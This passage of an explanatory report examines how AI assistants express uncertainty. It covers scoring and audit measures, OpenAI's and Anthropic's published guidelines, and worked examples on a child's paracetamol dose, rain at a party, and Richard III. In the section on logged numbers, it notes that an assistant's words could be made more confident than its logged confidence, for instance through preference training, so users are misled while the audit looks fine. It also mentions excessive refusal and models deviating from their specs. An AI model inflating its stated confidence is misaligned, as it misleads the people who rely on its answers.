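Each person in the second group either acts on the answer or checks it first. Acting on a right answer earns 10 points. Checking reveals the truth but deducts 4 points, leaving 6. Acting on a wrong answer earns nothing when the stakes are low and loses 30 points when they are high. Acting therefore scores better on average than checking when the answer has more than a 60% chance of being right in the low-stakes version, or more than 90% in the high-stakes version.

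The table shows the average points per question for an assistant that gives an answer every time and is right 85% of the time.

| What the reader does | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on every answer | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Checks every answer | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Acts on right answers, checks wrong ones | 9.4 | 9.4 |

The last row shows the highest score that good confidence information could achieve. When the stakes are high, a reader who trusts every answer does worse than one who checks everything, even though the assistant is usually right. An assistant that always said "I don't know" would lead readers to check every time, which earns 6 points, so it can't get the highest score by refusing to answer.

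If readers earn 5 points with the bare answers and 7 with the ordinary replies, the assistant's wording has helped them decide. Equal scores mean the wording hasn't helped, even if the assistant's calibration looks good.

**Reported measures.** The evaluators should publish these results separately, because a single total could let higher accuracy hide worse confidence.

| Measure | Problem it can reveal |
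|---|---|
| Right, wrong and withheld answers, by difficulty | Guessing, excessive refusal or giving up on hard questions |
| Joint score and Brier score of the stated percentages | Numbers that don't match the outcomes |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, by subject | Overconfidence or underconfidence |
| AUROC | The same confidence for right and wrong answers |
| Brier score of readers' estimates in ordinary chat | Wording that misleads people |
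| Change in estimates when only style varies | A persuasive or timid tone |
| Decision points compared with bare answers | Confidence that people can't use |

With 400 questions, the margin of error on the Brier score would be about ±0.025 if the squared differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. This is precise enough to distinguish a good assistant from a poor one, but not to rank two assistants with similar scores or certify an assistant's calibration in each subject. Adding readers doesn't reduce this margin, because they judge the same 400 answers.

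## When should an assistant give a number, and in what form?

An evaluation can show whether one way of expressing doubt helps people more than another, but each developer still has to choose a default, and some have published theirs.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. The February 2025 version had the same rule. The assistant could say "I don't know" if it had no leading guess, "I think" or "it might be" if it had a shaky guess, and "if my sources are correct" when the source of the doubt mattered.

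The rule was only a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, so the maker of a tax app could have enabled percentages. It applied only to confidence, not to quantities. The assistant could answer "100-150" when asked how many large animal species died out in the last ice age, but "127" broke the rules because it was too exact.

The Spec's rule of thumb was to mention uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". This is hard to reconcile with avoiding percentages. If an answer is worth checking only when it is less than 80% likely to be right, the user needs to know whether "I think" means 60% or 90%.

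The same document ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. How much hedging this encourages depends on the gaps between them, which the Spec didn't give. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 0, −2 and −6 points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

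hedged: 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*)

confident: 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*)

Hedging is better than a confident answer when *p* is below 80%, and saying nothing is better than hedging when *p* is below 40%. With these values, "I think" would mean a 40–80% chance, which an auditor could check. Other values would give "I think" a different range.

OpenAI later revised the Spec on 18 August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removing outdated guidance for models that predate step-by-step reasoning, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

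The October revision also dropped most of the detailed style guidance, which may have included the rule on percentages. The release notes for both revisions, collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, don't mention percentages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, though he objected that the deleted "style" included whole sections, such as one on being curious. The 2025 rule is a useful example of a policy, but OpenAI may no longer use it.

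Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated and open about how confident it is, but it can use its judgement about whether to express that confidence in words or numbers. This difference from OpenAI's document fits Mowshowitz's broader comparison of the two, in which OpenAI relies more on rules of action and Anthropic more on character.

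Models don't always follow written guidelines. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with prompts based on guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found "significant and consistent discrepancies" between the guidelines and the models' behaviour. Language models did the grading, so some of these discrepancies may be grading errors. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced its own tests of how well models follow its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). In October, the company still said that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

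### Five policies compared

A developer could choose any of these defaults:

| Policy | What the user gains | What an auditor can check | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | Natural wording that is quick to read | Little, unless the developer publishes a lexicon | People read the same word as very different probabilities |
| Numbers on request | A number for anyone who wants one | Only the answers people asked about | Those who most need a number may not ask |
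| A number with a word | An estimate they can compare with the stakes | Every answer | Bad numbers look as exact as good ones |
| Numbers only with a tested record | Numbers that have earned some trust | Each number against its record | A missing number may look like certainty |
| Words shown, number logged | Natural wording | The logged number | The words can mislead while the log looks good |

Using only words doesn't fix a bad estimate, and it makes the error harder to detect. The best argument for doing so anyway is that a model may not have a reliable number. Its stated percentage can change when someone rewords the question, and "I think so" at least sounds as rough as the estimate is. Words also suit spoken conversation.

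Giving numbers only on request, as under OpenAI's 2025 rule, spares people who find percentages unhelpful. But Warren and colleagues found that few people ask, and those who do may ask mainly when an answer already looks suspicious. Auditors who checked those answers would then learn little about the ones nobody questioned.

Research on readers best supports pairing a word with a number, as in "probably, about 80%", because readers understand a word much better when its numeric range is beside it. Doing this for every claim in a long reply would be tiresome, so the assistant could do it only for the one claim the user will act on. However, this policy would require a number even on subjects where the model's numbers are unreliable.

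Requiring a tested record solves that problem and also makes clear what a figure such as 80% is a percentage of. The assistant could say, "In tests, 332 of 400 answers like this one were right." The developer has to decide which answers count as "like this one". Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of questions about dates, 85% of questions about tax deadlines and 70% of questions about deadlines that changed in the past year. A question about a tax deadline that has just changed belongs to all three groups, so the assistant could accurately give any of the three figures. The narrowest group is usually the most relevant, but if it had only 40 tested answers, the 70% figure would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

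Under this policy, the assistant also needs something to say when there is no record. "I don't have a tested figure for this kind of question" is clumsy, but it is better than saying nothing, which users could take for certainty.

### A word on the screen and a number in the log

If an assistant shows the user a word such as "probably" and logs a number, it seems the conversation can stay natural and still be audited. The user has no percentage to misread, and the auditor doesn't have to guess what the word meant.

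However, the audit scores numbers the user never saw. Suppose an assistant logs 95% for 100 answers and 65% for another 100, and both figures are perfectly calibrated. If it shows users "probably" for all 200, the logged numbers have an AUROC of 0.73 and the words have an AUROC of 0.5. Users can't tell which answers are most worth checking, even though the log contains that information.

Readers' interpretations add another gap. Suppose an assistant logs 80% confidence in an answer but tells readers "probably". If half of them take that to mean 50% and the other half take it to mean 90%, their average expected Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.16 for the logged figure.

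A developer could also make the words more confident without changing the numbers. Replacing "probably" with "almost certainly" for answers logged at 80% might please raters, and the calibration result would stay the same. Training on people's preferences could have the same effect without any bad intent.

Whether the phrase and the number agree depends partly on how the system produces them. If software picks the phrase from a published lexicon after the model has fixed its number, the phrase will match the number as the lexicon defines it, but the rest of the reply could still contradict it, for instance by adding "so you have plenty of time". If the model writes the phrase and the number separately, they may disagree, as they did in the small model that Mazzaccara and colleagues studied.

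The log should therefore include the full text that the user saw, the number, and the exact claim the number refers to. An auditor could draw a sample, ask lay readers how likely each answer seems to be correct, and compare their estimates with the logged numbers. The size of the gap between the two deserves as much attention as the calibration result.

Letting users reveal the number would also help, because the company would no longer be withholding a relevant estimate from the person relying on it. But judging by Wintle and colleagues' experiment, many users wouldn't look, so this option can't make up for a misleading word.

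### Saying what is doubtful and how to check it

Users can judge from a percentage how much to worry, but not what to do about it. If an assistant says "I'm 80% sure it's 31 January", the user knows there is a one in five chance of error but not where it comes from. With "It's 31 January if you file online; paper returns are due earlier", the user can resolve the doubt immediately.

Many of the examples in OpenAI's 2025 Spec work this way. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a code that a computer can calculate exactly but a language model can't reliably guess. The Spec recommends that the assistant say it isn't sure and name a tool that can do the calculation. In another, the assistant gives a flawed solution to a maths problem but points out the assumption it doubts. The Spec treats this as a minor fault, but a confident wrong solution as a violation of its rules.

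There are good objections to replacing percentages with reasons. A model's explanation may leave out what drove its estimate, as Sarfati and colleagues found with a forecasting model. Longer explanations also make readers more confident in an answer, whether or not it is right. Advice such as "check with a professional" becomes useless if the assistant attaches it to every answer.

An auditor can also test the reasons an assistant gives for being unsure, though this takes more work than scoring a number. Suppose an assistant warns that a deadline may have changed since its training and suggests a page to check. The auditor can measure how often answers with that warning were wrong, whether a changed deadline was the cause, and whether checking the page would have revealed the mistake. The warning is not useful if it appears equally often on right and wrong answers, or if the page doesn't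 settle the question.

Whether an assistant should give a number depends partly on how hard the answer is to check. If the user can check it in a few seconds, telling them where to look is more useful than any percentage. If checking is slow, expensive or impossible, the user has to act despite the remaining doubt, and a number helps them weigh it.

### Fitting the wording to the listener

Ulmer and colleagues argue for "anthropomimetic uncertainty", meaning that assistants should to some degree imitate how people express doubt. A doctor describes an uncertain diagnosis differently to a colleague than to a frightened patient, based on what each of them knows, what is at stake and how they are likely to take it. An assistant that uses the same set of phrases for everybody doesn't take these factors into account.

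Assistants are getting more of the information they would need to suit a number to each user. The October 2026 Model Spec has new guidance on using past chats and memories, so an assistant might remember that one user is a nurse and another dislikes percentages. It could give the nurse a dose in milligrams per kilogram and tell the other user "about 8 answers in 10 like this are right".

However, an assistant shouldn't always imitate how people choose between words and numbers. People often use words because they have only a vague sense of the probability, and sometimes to be polite. Neither is a good reason for an assistant to withhold a well-tested estimate of 80%. A user's nationality or age is a poor guide to how they interpret "likely".

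An assistant that adapts its wording to the user may also change how much confidence it expresses. Given the same evidence, it might tell a user who likes decisive answers "it's 31 January" and a cautious one "it may be 31 January". The estimate should be the same for both users, even if one sees a percentage and the other a frequency. Auditors could check this by asking the same question from accounts with different histories and having people like the intended users judge how sure each reply sounds.

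### A child's dose of medicine

A parent in Britain asks how much liquid paracetamol to give a four-year-old. A single dose of the weaker syrup, at 120 mg per 5 ml, is 10 ml. The stronger syrup has 250 mg per 5 ml, so 10 ml of it would be about double the right dose.

Suppose the assistant is 98% sure that 10 ml is the right dose of the weaker syrup, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the parent has that syrup. The chance that 10 ml is right for the parent's bottle is then 0.8 × 0.98, or about 78%.

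| Policy | What the assistant says |
|---|---|
| Words only | "It's probably 10 ml." |
| Numbers on request | "It's probably 10 ml." If asked: "I'm 78% sure that 10 ml is the right single dose from your bottle." |
| A number with a word | "It's probably 10 ml. I'm about 78% sure that this is the right single dose from your bottle." |
| Numbers only with a tested record | "If the label says 120 mg in 5 ml, a single dose is 10 ml. In tests, 98% of my answers like this about children's doses were right." |
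| Words shown, number logged | "It's probably 10 ml." The log records 78% for "10 ml is the right single dose from this bottle". |

The reply with a tested record is the safest of these, mainly because it mentions the label. A record of answers about doses doesn't show how reliably the assistant can guess which bottle is in somebody's cupboard, so the assistant has to separate its answer about the dose from its guess about the bottle.

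The 78% is the assistant's actual confidence, but it combines a large doubt about the medicine's strength, which the parent can resolve, with a small one about the dose itself. It would be better to ask first, "Does the label say 120 mg or 250 mg in 5 ml? The right amount depends on it, and the label should also list doses by age." Once the parent has checked the strength, the assistant's confidence rises to 98%, and the parent can check the dose on the label. Similarly, when a photo of a pill bottle was blurry, the 2025 Model Spec had the assistant ask for the name of the medicine instead of guessing.

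### The chance of rain at a party

A user in Leeds is planning a garden party for Saturday afternoon and wonders whether to hire a tent for £40. Without the tent, rain would ruin £200 worth of food. The tent is worth hiring if the chance of rain is above 40/200, or 20%. The official forecast gives a 30% chance of rain in Leeds at some point between 2 pm and 5 pm.

| Policy | What the assistant says |
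|---|---|
| Words only | "It'll probably stay dry, though rain is possible." |
| Numbers on request | "It'll probably stay dry, though rain is possible." If asked: "The official forecast gives a 30% chance of some rain in Leeds between 2 and 5 pm on Saturday." |
| A number with a word | "It'll probably stay dry, but there's a 30% chance of some rain in Leeds between 2 and 5 pm on Saturday." |
| Numbers only with a tested record | "The official forecast gives a 30% chance of some rain in Leeds between 2 and 5 pm on Saturday. When it says 30%, it rains about 30% of the time." |
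| Words shown, number logged | "It'll probably stay dry, though rain is possible." The log records 30% for "some rain in Leeds between 2 and 5 pm on Saturday". |

Here, saying there's a 30% chance of rain is clearly more useful than saying "It'll probably stay dry", which is true but suggests that the user can skip the tent. Without a tent, the expected loss is 30% of £200, or £60, which is more than the tent costs. The user can't remove the doubt by looking anything up, and the weather service is the best source for the figure, provided its record shows that it rains about 30% of the time when it forecasts a 30% chance.

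The log has to state what each probability refers to. Suppose an assistant says the afternoon will probably be dry, and the log records a 30% chance of rain. Dry weather has a 70% chance, so an auditor who took 30% as the assistant's confidence in its reply would score it wrongly. The log should also record separately how sure the assistant was that it had found the forecast for the right place and day.

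### The Princes in the Tower

A user asks whether Richard III had his nephews killed. The boys, Edward V and his younger brother, disappeared from public view in 1483 while living in the Tower of London. Many historians suspect Richard, but nobody has proved what happened. Suppose the assistant estimates a 75% chance that Richard had them killed.

| Policy | What the assistant says |
|---|---|
| Words only | "He probably did, but nobody has proved it." |
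| Numbers on request | "He probably did, but nobody has proved it." If asked: "I'd put the chance that Richard ordered their deaths at roughly 75%." |
| A number with a word | "He probably did. I'd put the chance that Richard ordered their deaths at roughly 75%, but nobody has proved it." |
| Numbers only with a tested record | "Many historians suspect him, but nobody has proved it. I can't give a tested figure for a question like this." |
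| Words shown, number logged | "He probably did, but nobody has proved it." The log records 75% for "Richard III ordered the deaths", marked as impossible to settle. |

A person can sensibly be 75% sure of a claim about a historical event, but an auditor can't score that estimate without an agreed answer. A user could also easily take it to mean that three-quarters of historians accept the claim, which is a different statement that a survey could settle. Logging the number is of little use here, except that it lets an auditor count how many of the assistant's claims nobody can check.

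The assistant can help more by separating what is known from what is disputed. For example, when a user asked why one company wanted to buy another, the 2025 Model Spec recommended giving the reported reasons and noting that neither company had confirmed them. It rejected both an explanation stated as fact and a reply that it was "hard to say". For the princes, the assistant could say that the boys disappeared in 1483, that Richard had a motive because they had a rival claim to his throne, and that some of the best-known accusations against him date from the reigns of the Tudors, who had overthrown him. An auditor can check each of these statements, even though nobody can score the 75% estimate.
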